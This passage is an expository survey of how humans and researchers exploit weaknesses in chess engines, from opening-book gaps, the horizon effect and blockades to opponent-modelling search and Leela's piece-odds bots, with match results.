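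Kasparov had also tried to avoid Deep Blue's stored knowledge in the previous game. *A new era*, by Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich, reports that he planned to play a variation that the computer would not find in its database. But Deep Blue took its first nine moves from the ordinary book and the next eight automatically from the extended book, and it still had small bonuses to guide it on moves 18 and 19. By the time Kasparov played something new, on move 19, Deep Blue had a very comfortable position, and it went on to win.

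Kasparov lost the first game of his 1996 match against Deep Blue. The Independent's *Chess* column suggested that he had developed a bishop to an unusual square to get the computer out of its opening book, and judged that the move did him more harm than good.

Leaving the book worked better against Deep Junior, an Israeli program that Kasparov played in 2003. In their third game, he changed the order of his opening moves and got the program out of its book, according to ChessBase's *Deep Junior strikes back*. He got the better position, but the program slowly equalised, and Kasparov then blundered and lost. A missing book entry can therefore matter against a world champion who knows how to exploit the resulting position, but a random mover or a weak player would gain much less from it.

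### When the stored move is decisive

A stored move hurt Kasparov badly in the last game of the 1997 match. On move seven he attacked a knight with a pawn, and Deep Blue replied by sacrificing the knight. Kasparov resigned after 19 moves. He later explained, as quoted in Chessprogramming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, that he knew the sacrifice was strong but did not expect a computer to give up a piece without a concrete gain in sight. He assumed the move was not in Deep Blue's book. Lichess' *Kasparov's ruin* says the programmers had added exactly this variation the day before.

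Schaeffer and Plaat, writing soon after the match, thought Kasparov had played two moves in the wrong order. If his own account is right, he instead gambled on what the book contained and was wrong. A player who wants to exploit a gap in a book needs to know where it is, which is difficult when the owner can fill it overnight.

An opening book can also make a program lose. Because the program plays a stored move without calculating, it will repeat an error in the book even if a second of search would have revealed it. Such errors can come from a typing mistake, a bad move in an old game, or theory that later players have refuted. Automatic books can also include moves that are popular only because nobody has found the best reply.

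An opponent who finds an error of this kind will want to stay in the book until the program plays the bad move. This requires preparing specific moves rather than playing nonsense. Program teams prepared such surprises for one another. At one computer tournament, the program Bebe played moves from its private book and seemed to catch another program, Chess Machine Schröder, unprepared.

Deep Blue's extended book gave some protection against bad opening theory. If a popular move lost a piece within the search depth, a half-pawn bonus could not make up for it, and the computer would choose another move. Moves that it played automatically did not have this protection.

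### Replaying a won game

A program that always chooses the same move in the same position will repeat a whole game if its opponent repeats the same moves. Someone who has beaten it once can beat it again from memory, without understanding the moves. A weak player who learns such a line is a very simple fitted adversary, who can win that one game against that one program and perhaps no other.

A weak player should in principle be able to beat even a modern engine by memorising a winning line, apriiori argues, so long as the engine does not randomise its moves and its computing power does not vary. An engine that could always draw against perfect play would be safe even if it never varied its moves, but apriiori doubts that today's engines are that strong. apriiori does not give a winning line. Finding one would be very hard, and a weak player would presumably need help from another engine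 or a much longer search. Once the line was found, the player would only have to memorise one sequence, because the engine would always give the same replies, and 40 moves are no harder to memorise than a few friends' telephone directory entries.

Random choice from the book makes this much less reliable. Suppose that the program chooses between two equally weighted moves in each of five book positions. The probability that it makes the same five choices as in the earlier game is

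(1/2)⁵ = 1/32.

If the program repeats its earlier choice with 80% probability in each of five positions, it repeats all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 1/3, so a strong preference for one move weakens the protection that random choice provides. This randomness helps an imperfect program, unlike a perfect player, because the opponent cannot be sure of reaching a known mistake.

The search can also vary. An engine that searches for a fixed number of seconds examines fewer positions when the computer is busy. If it uses several processor cores, small differences in their timing can change the order in which it examines positions. Either effect may change its choice between moves it rates almost equally, and so take the game away from the memorised line. An engine that searches a fixed number of positions on one core, starting each game with empty memory, will usually repeat itself exactly.

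Programs can also learn from their results, for example by lowering the weight of a book move after a loss. Suppose that three moves have weights of 6, 3 and 1, so the program chooses the first 60% of the time. If it loses with that move and halves the move's weight, the probability falls to 3/7, or 43%. After another loss it falls to 1.5/5.5, or 27%. The memorised win works less often after each loss, although the program may lose several times before the move becomes rare.

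This method can penalize the wrong move. If the program left its book with a good position and blundered on move 30, lowering the weight of the opening makes the program less likely to play a good line and does not correct the blunder. A program can reduce this problem by storing the later positions that it misjudged, with corrected scores, and consulting them during its search. It can then avoid repeating the mistake even if a different sequence of moves leads to the same position.

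### Current engines without books

Many modern engines leave the opening book to the graphical interface, a separate program that displays the board. The interface looks up the position and plays the stored moves for the engine. If the user switches the book off, the engine calculates from the first move. Engines with neural-network evaluations still benefit from having trained on many early-game positions. That training also affects how they judge unfamiliar positions, whereas a book entry helps only in the position it was stored for.

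Engine tournaments routinely make programs play openings they did not choose. In the Top Chess Engine Championship, a leading competition between engines, the organisers select the opening moves, and the engines do not use their own books. Two engines normally play each opening twice, with colours reversed. The organisers often pick lines that favour one side, because the strongest engines draw too many games from balanced positions. They have also held events in Fischer random chess, where the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements, so most stored openings are useless from the first move.

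These tournaments show that good play does not depend on a private opening book, but all the opponents are strong engines, so they do not directly test how engines handle nonsense moves. Blass's 2024 matches did, because the random mover soon reached positions that no opening book would cover. The engines never lost, even at very shallow search depths.

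## How humans beat chess engines with slow and closed play

For years, human players exploited the way chess engines search by blocking the position with pawns, making quiet waiting moves and letting the engine make its own mistakes. This worked better than getting the engine out of its opening book, which gained them little because the engine could still search.

### The horizon effect

A program that searches to a fixed depth has no information about what happens beyond that depth. If a threat takes one ply longer than the search, the program plays as though the threat did not exist. Programmers call this the *horizon effect*.

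Suppose an engine searches six plies, three moves of its own and three replies, and its evaluation only counts material. The opponent has a pawn that needs five moves to become a queen. The engine's king can stop this pawn if it sets out at once, or it can capture a loose pawn on the other side of the board. The new queen would appear on ply 10, beyond the six-ply search. Within the search, going after the first pawn wins no material and scores 0, while the capture scores +1, so the engine takes the loose pawn.

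| Engine's turn | Plies until the new queen | Within a six-ply search? | Can the king still stop the pawn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | No | Yes, if it starts now |
| Second | 8 | No | No |
| Third | 6 | Yes | No |

Once the search reaches the queen, the engine may worsen its position by delaying the promotion. Suppose it can give up a pawn to force the opponent to spend a move replying. The queen then appears on ply 8 instead of ply 6, outside the search again, so the engine's score includes the lost pawn but not the queen. The engine therefore gives up the pawn, and the opponent still gets the queen.

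The engine would have to search ten plies instead of six to find the danger on the first turn. Four extra plies multiply the work by 30² = 900, assuming 30 legal moves per position and ideal alpha-beta pruning. Real engines search further along captures and checks, but a pawn advancing up the board involves neither. They also give a bonus for advanced pawns, which would help here but not against every slow plan.

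In 1993, the Danish player Svend Hamann won a rapid game in Copenhagen against a machine named Deep Blue, an early relative of the one that later beat Kasparov. The machine had a good position but lost its advantage within a few moves. JBNielsen, in the TalkChess thread *24 February 1993*, calls the game a good example of the horizon effect, because later analysis found that the machine would have avoided the bad moves with only a few more seconds.

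Blocked positions made the problem worse. In an open position, a bad move usually loses material within a few moves, soon enough for the search to find the loss. When the pawns are locked, a player may need ten or more quiet moves to bring the pieces to better squares before either side can capture anything. Nearly every line the engine examines then ends with the same material, so its search can hardly distinguish useful moves from useless ones. Such positions have fewer legal moves, which lets the engine search somewhat deeper, but often not deep enough.

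However, reaching a blocked position was easier than winning from it. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* describes a match between the grandmaster Rustam Kasimdzhanov and a version of the program Fritz. Kasimdzhanov got the kind of closed position he wanted and had an advantage, but he eventually had to open the position to win, and open positions suit a computer's calculation.

### Levy against Chess 4.7

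In 1968 David Levy bet the AI pioneer John McCarthy and others that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. In 1978 he won the deciding match against Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University. Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, gives the score as 4.5–1.5. Other accounts give 3.5–1.5, because the players did not need to play the sixth game.

Levy planned to do very little and make no mistakes. He avoided exchanges of threats and kept the position quiet. A program has to move on its turn even if its search finds nothing to attack or defend, so it plays whichever move slightly raises its evaluation, such as a pawn push that gains space. Pawns cannot move backwards, so a few pushes can leave permanent weaknesses that a patient opponent can attack much later.

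Chess 4.7 won one game, which Regan lists as the first computer win over a master. In that game, Levy dropped his waiting plan and opened with a sharp gambit. The gambit led to the kind of position in which the program's calculation mattered most, though one game isn't enough to establish that it was why he lost.

Levy was still a much stronger player than Chess 4.7 and might have won with ordinary play. A game against an engine stronger than its human opponent is a better test of slow play.

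### Nakamura against Rybka

Thirty years later Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster and one of the best blitz players in the world, beat Rybka, the leading engine of the time, on the Internet Chess Club. Each side had three minutes for the whole game, with no time added per move. According to Chessgames.com's *Rybka (Computer)*, Rybka won the world computer championship in 2007 and 2008, though the organisers later took away its titles for plagiarising other programs.

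A human win was surprising in this setting. Harding argues in *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?* that faster games favour the machine, because people short of time make simple tactical mistakes. Kasparov made such a mistake in the second game of his 2003 match against X3D Fritz, in a position that had been quite good for him. But he won the next game, in which blocked pawns left the program moving its pieces back and forth. Blocked positions contain few tactics for a person to miss, even with seconds left.

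Copeland, who watched the game live and recalls some of the background from memory, gives the fullest account of it in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*. Nakamura, playing black, opened badly by normal standards. He let Rybka advance its pawns and take space until the pawns had blocked the whole board.

Nakamura then gave up each of his rooks for a bishop or knight, a trade that players call an *exchange* and count as a loss of about two pawns. Rooks need open lines, so his were worth little behind a wall of pawns, and Rybka's extra material could not get through the wall either.

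The sacrifices mattered because of the *fifty-move rule*, under which a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. An engine tries to avoid this draw when it rates itself far ahead rather than equal, and the two exchange sacrifices put Rybka far ahead on material.

Suppose an engine searches 12 plies ahead and is four pawns ahead by its own evaluation. The game is drawn after 100 plies without a capture or pawn move. After 88 such plies, the search reaches the draw, and every line of quiet moves scores 0. A pawn move that loses a pawn restarts the count and still scores about +3, so the engine plays it. If that move opens the position in the opponent's favour, but the damage takes 20 plies to appear, the search will miss the damage. A perfect player would see that the pawn move is worse than a draw and take the draw. Some engines also have a contempt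 setting, which makes them avoid draws even more.

Rybka did much the same. As the draw approached, it pushed a pawn to break the blockade, which Copeland calls a serious error. By then it was also very short of time, and it missed a chance to set up a solid defence. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens as a joke, and gave checkmate on move 271. He had three minutes for the whole game and averaged less than 0.7 seconds per move.

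Rybka also lost a game to another engine, Zappa, after avoiding a draw in this way. Zappa had no winning chances in the position, but *What a way to win* explains that its human operator declined a draw because he knew Rybka would soon sacrifice a pawn to escape the fifty-move rule. The operator exploited this weakness by keeping the game going, so Zappa itself needed no special strategy.

### Is this nonsense?

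Every stage of Nakamura's plan depended on how the engine chose its moves. A long stretch of the game would still have looked like nonsense to a spectator, because he was moving pieces back and forth behind his pawns, and for much of that time it hardly mattered which piece he moved.

He also had plenty of practice. Mackenzie (2008), in *More on computers and humans*, cites a reader's report that Nakamura regularly sacrificed material against an online computer, built a blockade and drew by the fifty-move rule. The computer was rated about 3600 and he about 3300. At that gap the Elo formula gives him an expected score of only 0.15, so each draw raised his rating. Another reader insisted that he played these games as training, not for the rating points. Copeland remembers several masters working out methods by trial and error against an engine that repeated its mistakes because it could not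 learn from earlier games.

Nobody seems to have counted the games Nakamura lost while he was working this method out, so we cannot tell from his famous win how often the method succeeded. The win does show that he fitted it to his opponent. Giving up two exchanges for a blocked position would lose against many people, who could take their time preparing a pawn break to open a line for their rooks. So, like other adversaries fitted to one opponent, a player who relied on this method could beat the engine and still lose to ordinary masters.

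A random mover would have almost no chance of carrying it out. Imagine that someone hands it the finished blockade and that 19 of its 20 legal moves are harmless on every turn. The chance that it gets through 50 moves without playing the one bad move is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08.

That assumption is generous, and it covers only the waiting moves. The random mover would also have to build the blockade against an engine that is capturing its pieces, and then win the game once the engine opened the position. Nakamura could choose his waiting moves almost at random because he had already made sure most of them were safe.

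### Fortresses

A *fortress* is a defensive position that the side with more material cannot break down. Mackenzie, a chess player and writer, reached something close to one by accident in 2004. He was playing Fritz 7, with its strength reduced to a rating of about 2400, and had blundered away two exchanges. He thought he would have had no hope against a person. But Fritz delayed its pawn advances, traded off a useful bishop and then pushed its pawns in the wrong order, and by move 45 the position was completely blocked.

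Both sides then moved their pieces about for 49 moves, until Fritz restarted the fifty-move count with a pawn move on move 94. It did so again on move 142. Neither pawn move changed anything, and the game ended in a draw on move 192.

Mackenzie later gave a position from the game to Fritz 9, a newer version running at full strength. Fritz rated White 2.6 pawns ahead, and still did after fifteen minutes. He wrote that any person could see in fifteen seconds that White had no way through. In a postscript to the same article, though, he found some ways White could try to open the position by sacrificing a rook, and he was no longer sure that they all failed. Fritz's evaluation was probably too high, but the position was harder than Mackenzie had first thought.

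Extra time would have saved the 1993 Deep Blue, because the problem was just beyond its search depth. Time helps much less in a fortress, a position where extra material is useless. White is two exchanges up after 10 plies and still two exchanges up after 20, so a deeper search returns the same score. The engine would have to search 100 plies ahead to reach the fifty-move draw, or have an evaluation that recognises fortresses.

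Engines also misjudged simpler fortresses. In 2009 a visitor to the *Rybka (Computer)* page posted an ending in which White could draw by moving a single bishop back and forth. The program Junior 9 still rated Black 0.43 pawns ahead after a long search.

Mackenzie suggested that a programmer could add a routine to detect blockades, but expected trouble with positions that were almost blocked. Current engines use neural-network evaluations, which can learn such patterns from games, and Stockfish also lowers its evaluation as the fifty-move count rises. Both changes make it harder to beat an engine by blocking the position, but a network can still misjudge a blockade unlike those in its training games.

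### What tests of newer engines found

A tester can find errors in an engine without knowing the correct evaluation of any position. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr did this by giving Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, pairs of positions that must have the same value. Swapping the colours of all the pieces, turning the board round and giving the move to the other side leaves the player to move with the same prospects. Rotating the board also leaves the value unchanged if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. When a player has only one legal move, the value should be the same before and after it.

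Leela usually gave both positions in a pair similar scores. In a small share of pairs the scores were far apart, so at least one had to be wrong. More search reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. These results apply to Leela as it was in 2023. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that a newer network design has since made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger, though greater strength alone does not prove greater consistency.

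Other researchers have looked for positions whose best move takes an engine a long time to find. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, trained a model to compose puzzles with a single, surprising solution. They measured surprise mainly by *critical depth*, the search depth at which Stockfish first finds the solution. Training raised the share of puzzles that met their standard for surprise from 0.22% to 2.5%.

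In one of these puzzles, White leaves both rooks undefended to give a check. Black captures one, and White replies with a quiet queen move into the corner that gives up the other. White's queen and bishop then have an unstoppable attack. Stockfish needs a moment to find the first move, but then identifies it as the only winning move.

This is a mild form of the horizon effect, because a short search finds the lost rooks but only a longer one finds the attack. But Feng and colleagues rewarded puzzles that strong engines could solve and weak ones could not, and they used Stockfish to check the solutions. Their method would tend to reject any position that Stockfish never solves, so we can't use the puzzles to estimate how many such positions exist.

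### From a misjudged position to a lost game

None of these tests required anyone to beat the engine. An engine can give a position the wrong score and still choose the best move, if it makes a similar error about all the alternatives. It can also choose a worse move without losing. Fritz 7 misplayed a large advantage against Mackenzie and only drew, but it was never in danger of losing. Rybka lost to Nakamura because its wrong evaluation led it to choose a bad pawn move, and because Nakamura was good enough to win afterwards.

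To use a position that a researcher set up on the board in a real game, a player must also reach it from the starting position, against an engine that chooses half of the moves. Nakamura could do this against Rybka because the engine readily closed the position itself.

No human is known to have beaten a current top engine at full strength from the normal starting position. In 2014, Naroditsky wrote in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* that even Magnus Carlsen, the world champion, would have no chance in a short match against a top engine. Nakamura played Stockfish that year with advice from an older version of Rybka. *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* reports that he scored half a point from two games with this help, although Stockfish had no opening book or endgame tables. He lost the other half of the match by the same score. Engines have become much stronger since then.

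Other engines sometimes beat Stockfish. Monroe and colleagues report that Leela defeated it in the final of a recent Top Chess Engine Championship cup. But Leela is itself a top engine and beats nearly all other opponents too.

No adversary trained to beat a particular strong chess engine is known to have succeeded, and chess has no published counterpart to the attack on the Go program KataGo. The chess adversary that Timbers and colleagues trained beat only an early version of its victim.

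## Piece-odds chess, where the best move depends on a weak opponent

Humans can still beat a top chess engine if the engine starts with fewer pieces. Strong players have long given weaker ones this handicap, called *odds*, to make their games competitive. At knight odds, the stronger side starts without one of its knights, and at queen odds, without its queen.

The minimax guarantee is of little use to the side that gives odds. From the normal starting position, an engine can play soundly and wait for a weak opponent to make mistakes. An engine that starts a knight down would almost certainly lose to perfect play, so minimax play guarantees it nothing better than a loss. It can win only if the opponent makes mistakes, so it does better with moves that make mistakes likely.

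A search that assumes perfect replies does not look for such moves. An engine that could calculate every line to the end would score every move in a lost position as −1, so it might choose one that a beginner could answer. Real engines play the move with the highest evaluation, which may be just as easy to answer. Suppose exchanging queens leaves the engine 5.0 pawns behind, and keeping them leaves it 5.6 behind after the best reply. The engine exchanges queens and reaches a simple ending that most club players can win.

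### A safe move and a tricky move

Count a win as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0, and suppose that an engine must choose between two moves. Move A is quiet. It scores 0.55 on average against this particular opponent, and 0.5 against an opponent who always finds the best reply. Move B sets a trap. It scores 0.2 if the opponent finds the refutation and 0.9 otherwise. If this opponent has a 0.3 chance of finding it, move B averages

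0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69.

Minimax search compares the worst cases, 0.5 and 0.2, and chooses A. A player who knows the opponent compares the averages, 0.55 and 0.69, and chooses B. If the opponent finds the refutation with probability q, B averages 0.9 − 0.7q, which equals A's average of 0.55 when q = 0.5. So B is better only against opponents who find the refutation less than half the time.

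A trap risks less when the position is already bad. Suppose the engine is a rook down and a quiet move has an expected score of only 0.05. A trap scores 0 if the opponent refutes it and 0.5 if not. The trap is better if the opponent misses the refutation more than one time in ten.

### Search with a model of the opponent

In 1983, Andrew Reibman and Bruce Ballard published a search method for playing against fallible opponents. Their method takes a weighted average over all the opponent's replies, with more weight on the better ones, whereas minimax search counts only the best reply. Against a strong opponent, nearly all the weight falls on the best reply, so the result is close to minimax. For an opponent who moves at random, the weights would be equal.

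Peter Jansen studied what he called speculative play in the early 1990s. One of his test cases was the ending of king and queen against king and rook, which the side with the queen can nearly always win, though people find it difficult. A defender that follows a tablebase picks the move that postpones the loss longest. Jansen looked for defences that a human was likely to answer wrongly, even if they would lose sooner against correct play.

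*Opponent-model search*, which two research groups introduced independently in 1993, requires more specific knowledge, namely how the opponent evaluates positions. For each opponent turn in its search, the program uses the opponent's evaluation to predict the reply, then scores that reply with its own, better evaluation.

Suppose the opponent only counts material and can either capture a pawn or make a quiet king move. The opponent model predicts the capture because it gains a pawn. In the program's own evaluation, it is 3 pawns ahead after the capture, because the capture opens a line to the opponent's king, and 1 pawn behind after the king move. Minimax search scores the position as −1, and opponent-model search scores it as +3. Jeroen Donkers and colleagues later extended opponent-model search to several possible opponents, each with its own probability.

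### Contempt

Engines have a simpler setting for weaker opponents, called *contempt*, which makes the engine avoid draws and simplification. In its oldest form, contempt lowers the score of a draw. If a draw counts as −0.3 pawns instead of 0, the engine declines a repetition when it can keep a position it rates at −0.2. This does nothing for an engine that is five pawns behind, because a draw still scores far better than its position.

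Leela's contempt setting goes further by adjusting the network's estimated chances of a win, a draw and a loss for the rating difference between the players. Suppose that against an equal opponent, a quiet line would draw 30% of games and lose the rest, for a score of 0.15, while a sharp line would win 5% and draw 10%, for a score of 0.10. After adjustment for a weaker opponent, the quiet line might draw 40%, for a score of 0.20, and the sharp line might win 20% and draw 15%, for a score of 0.275, so the search chooses the sharp line.

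For knight odds, Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) suggested calibrating the estimates for play at a 2700 rating and setting contempt to 250 points. Leela is more than 250 points stronger than almost any human, so the number is best understood as a setting that worked in tests. Contempt changes how Leela scores positions but not the probabilities that guide which moves it examines, so the developers recommended searching at least 10,000 positions per move. Human players can also use contempt to get opening ideas against someone rated 400 points lower, as Sadler explains in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*.

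Contempt worked less well as the odds grew. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play got worse quickly as more pieces were removed, especially bishops. The ordinary network evaluated positions as though the bishops were still on the board and did not account for the pawn weaknesses they would have covered. Its training games began with all the pieces in place, so these positions were outside its training distribution.

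### Training on human mistakes

In 2024, the developers began to train networks for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they had Leela with contempt give knight odds to an engine that imitates strong human players, then used those games to adjust an existing network. According to Larry Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, they have used between 100,000 and 500,000 games for each network, and training from scratch would have taken millions. Kaufman, a grandmaster, tests the odds versions and runs them on his home computers as *bots*, accounts that anyone can challenge on the website Lichess.

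In the training games, White always starts with pieces missing and plays like an engine, while Black always plays like a human. The network therefore learns to predict human moves for Black. On Black's turn, the search mostly examines the replies people tend to choose, and it favours positions in which those replies are mistakes. When Leela plays Black, the program has to swap the colours before it runs the network.

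The resulting moves can look strange. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, even though this objectively worsens its position. Leela also often chooses pawn structures that human players have rarely seen.

### Why longer searches made the bots weaker

Training did not solve a problem in the search itself. Monte Carlo tree search gives more visits to replies that turn out well for the opponent. If the refutation of move B gets 3 of the first 10 visits, move B averages 0.69 over those visits. As the search continues, nearly all the visits go to the refutation and the average falls towards 0.2. The program then rejects move B, even though the human opponent is no more likely to spot the trap.

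In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) proposed that the search stop adjusting the opponent's replies after a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move. From then on, it keeps choosing replies in the same proportions. With a limit of 10 visits, the refutation in the example keeps its 30% share however long the search runs. The program can use the extra time to improve its own moves. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against one fixed opponent.

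| Positions examined per move | Win rate with ordinary search | Win rate with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

The queen-odds bot won less often when ordinary search covered 20,000 positions than when it covered 800, so its developers had been limiting its search. With frozen replies, the bot kept improving as it searched more. Joshi reports that freezing the replies added about 150 Elo points against humans online.

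Freezing too early causes blunders, because the search may miss an obvious reply in only a few visits. Kolby McGowan, another developer, explains in the same thread as Kaufman that newer versions divide the search between ordinary visits, which catch most blunders, and frozen ones. But if the search runs long enough, the program still rejects its own traps.

### Results against strong players

The table shows Leela's main results at different odds. "3 + 2" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move.

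| Odds | Opponent | Time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 + 10 | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | 3 + 2 | 13 wins, 2 draws, 1 loss |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | 3 + 2 | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters, 2025 | Mostly 3 + 2 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90 + 30 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
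| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 3 + 1 | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Bullet, about a minute | Drew the match |

Nakamura, who had beaten Rybka from the normal starting position years earlier, lost ten games in a row at knight odds. His score of 12.5% was still better than the 4% that players in the world's top 50 had scored, without a win, in 80 earlier games against the same version (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura expected rook odds to be much easier, but he lost that match too.

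At queen-for-knight odds, Leela gives up its queen and the opponent gives up one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games. In the first 300 games, mostly at three minutes each, Leela scored more than 86%. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move, and Xiong won the prize several days later. The next-best player at that speed scored 25–32. The humans' wins took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second helped them considerably.

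These are blitz games, and Whittington (2026, *Queen for Knight challenge*) objected that they prove little because people make careless errors at that speed. Kaufman agreed that the bots would be several hundred Elo points weaker at long time controls, but found it harder to get titled players to play long games for small prizes and to rule out cheating.

The best test of slow play is the event in Jerusalem, where each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move and could win prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports an average rating of 2166 for Leela's rook-odds opponents. Leela scored 22 points from 31 games, a performance rating of 2321 by the Elo formula, even though it was playing at blitz speed against up to 12 people at once. In blitz against top-50 grandmasters, its performance rating at rook odds was 2909. Many of the Jerusalem players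 were teenagers, whose ratings often lag behind their strength, so Leela's true performance may have been higher than 2321.

No one in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game against Leela with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. Lichess calculates accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's. At two-knight odds, against mostly younger and lower-rated players, Leela won one game, drew three and lost one.

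A grandmaster with enough time can still win at knight odds. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* reports that Benjamin won the match, although Leela scored evenly when it gave up its king's knight. After the Jerusalem event, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that an evenly matched opponent in slow games would be rated about 2600 at knight odds and about 2400 at rook odds.

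### Results against amateurs

Most of the bots' games are against amateurs. By December 2025, the bots had played more than a million games, about 700,000 of them at queen odds. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player close to the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster, would break even at queen odds in blitz. One regular player told Kaufman they had won about 20% of some 1,400 games, many of them very fast. Kaufman, at 78, generally loses to the queen-odds bot at blitz and beats it when he has more time.

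Beginners can win when the odds are larger. In a discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a reader who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess played Leela without its bishops and knights, and needed about nine games to win one. The reader sacrificed some material to exchange pieces, which left Leela with too few to set many traps.

The game records probably make the bots look stronger than they are. People who start winning often stop or move on to smaller odds, while people who keep losing may keep trying. Leela moves quickly, which can tempt its opponents to play fast too. People may also resign early because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts another game. In one set of results, one user who had played more than a thousand games caused a visible spike for players rated 1400–1499.

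### An amateur against Stockfish

An ordinary engine gives a very different result at queen odds. A LessWrong user who estimated their rating at about 1100 played Stockfish 14 with various pieces missing. Stockfish had one second per move.

| Odds | Games | Result for the amateur |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 9 wins, 1 loss |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 wins, 2 losses |
| Rook | About 50 | 1 win, 1 draw, the rest losses |
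| Knight | A few | All losses |

The amateur's plan was to protect every piece and exchange as many as possible. At queen odds, the amateur starts with 39 points of material and Stockfish with 30, using the usual values of 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Exchanging all the bishops and knights reduces the totals to 27 and 18, which increases the amateur's lead from 30% to 50%. The exchanges also leave Stockfish fewer pieces to attack with.

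Rook odds were much harder for Stockfish's opponent than two-bishop odds, although a rook is usually valued at only one point less than two bishops. A rook starts in the corner and often does little until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the material. Kaufman's estimates for the starting position also put a rook well below two bishops. They are 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen, counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1.

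The experiment is small, and its four games at two-bishop odds are compatible with a true winning chance anywhere from about 7% to 93%. At rook odds, the amateur kept playing until the first win and had dozens of games to learn from. The amateur also calculated that two extra bishops were worth about 2,400 rating points, but the Elo formula is unreliable over such large gaps. The value of a piece also depends on how strong the players are. Kaufman has estimated that a knight is worth around 1,000 points when the weaker player is an international master, but perhaps 50 when the weaker player is an average eight-year-old, who is likely to lose a piece by accident anyway.

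Even so, Leela does much better than Stockfish at queen odds. The amateur won nine games out of ten against Stockfish, while Leela breaks even in blitz with players rated more than 1,000 points above the amateur. Some of that difference comes from the time limits. Another LessWrong user, rated about 2100 on Lichess, reported beating Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first try, but needing more than 50 very fast games to beat Leela once at queen odds. The same user could compete with Leela when playing with three minutes per game and a few seconds' increment.

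Marcogio9 gives a closer comparison, at knight odds, between Leela and Komodo Dragon, a strong conventional engine. Komodo Dragon scored 33% in three matches against grandmasters, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. Leela scored 83% in its match against Lenderman at the same time control. The opponents were different and the Lenderman match was unofficial, but a gap of 50 percentage points is hard to explain by those differences alone.

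Some of Leela's advantage may not depend on human weaknesses. Kaufman disagreed with a TalkChess member who suggested that its tricks would work badly against other engines. He argued that avoiding exchanges is sound against any opponent, because a side with 8 units of material against 9 has better chances than one with 4 against 5. In his tests, the odds bots did far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games. He expected a smaller advantage against traditional engines but did not give results.

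### When the model of the opponent is wrong

A player who relies on a model of the opponent gives up the minimax guarantee. If the opponent in the earlier example finds the refutation 80% of the time instead of 30%, move B averages only 0.34, and against an opponent who always finds it, the score is 0.2. Suppose the engine does not know whether it faces the weak opponent or a perfect one. Choosing B gains 0.69 − 0.55 = 0.14 against the weak opponent and loses 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30 against the perfect one. The engine should therefore choose B only if it is at least

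0.30 / (0.30 + 0.14) ≈ 68%

sure that the opponent is weak. Poker programs face the same trade-off when they try to exploit weak players without risking too much.

Opponent-model search can also go wrong when it predicts the reply correctly. It scores a move by the position after the expected reply, so if it overrates that position, it overrates the move. In minimax search, overrating the position after one reply often makes no difference, because another reply sets the score.

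Joshi measured what happens when two equally strong players each treat the other as weak. Two copies of Leela played normal chess against each other, each freezing the other's replies after a set number of visits. When that limit was very high, most games were draws. When it was a single visit, decisive games outnumbered draws by more than 2.5 to 1. Joshi attributes the change to both sides choosing moves that work against weak opponents but are objectively bad.

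A model can also overestimate the opponent. In Jerusalem, Leela's performance was about 100 points higher against titled players than against the whole field. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, the bot chooses moves as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. If the opening goes well for the human, the bot often allows an early draw by repetition. Weaker players accept the draw, although Leela would probably have beaten many of them by playing on.

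Patient opponents can exploit these habits. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, who has a Lichess rating of about 2080, played 14 blitz games at rook odds and described them in the thread on Nakamura's match. He locked the pawns and, in some games, moved his king back and forth between two squares for dozens of moves. He drew five games and lost nine. A draw with an extra rook is a poor result in theory, but the bot was beating grandmasters. Another Lichess player did better at knight odds by studying old gambits and finding, by trial and error, sharp opening lines in which the bot's habit of avoiding exchanges was risky.

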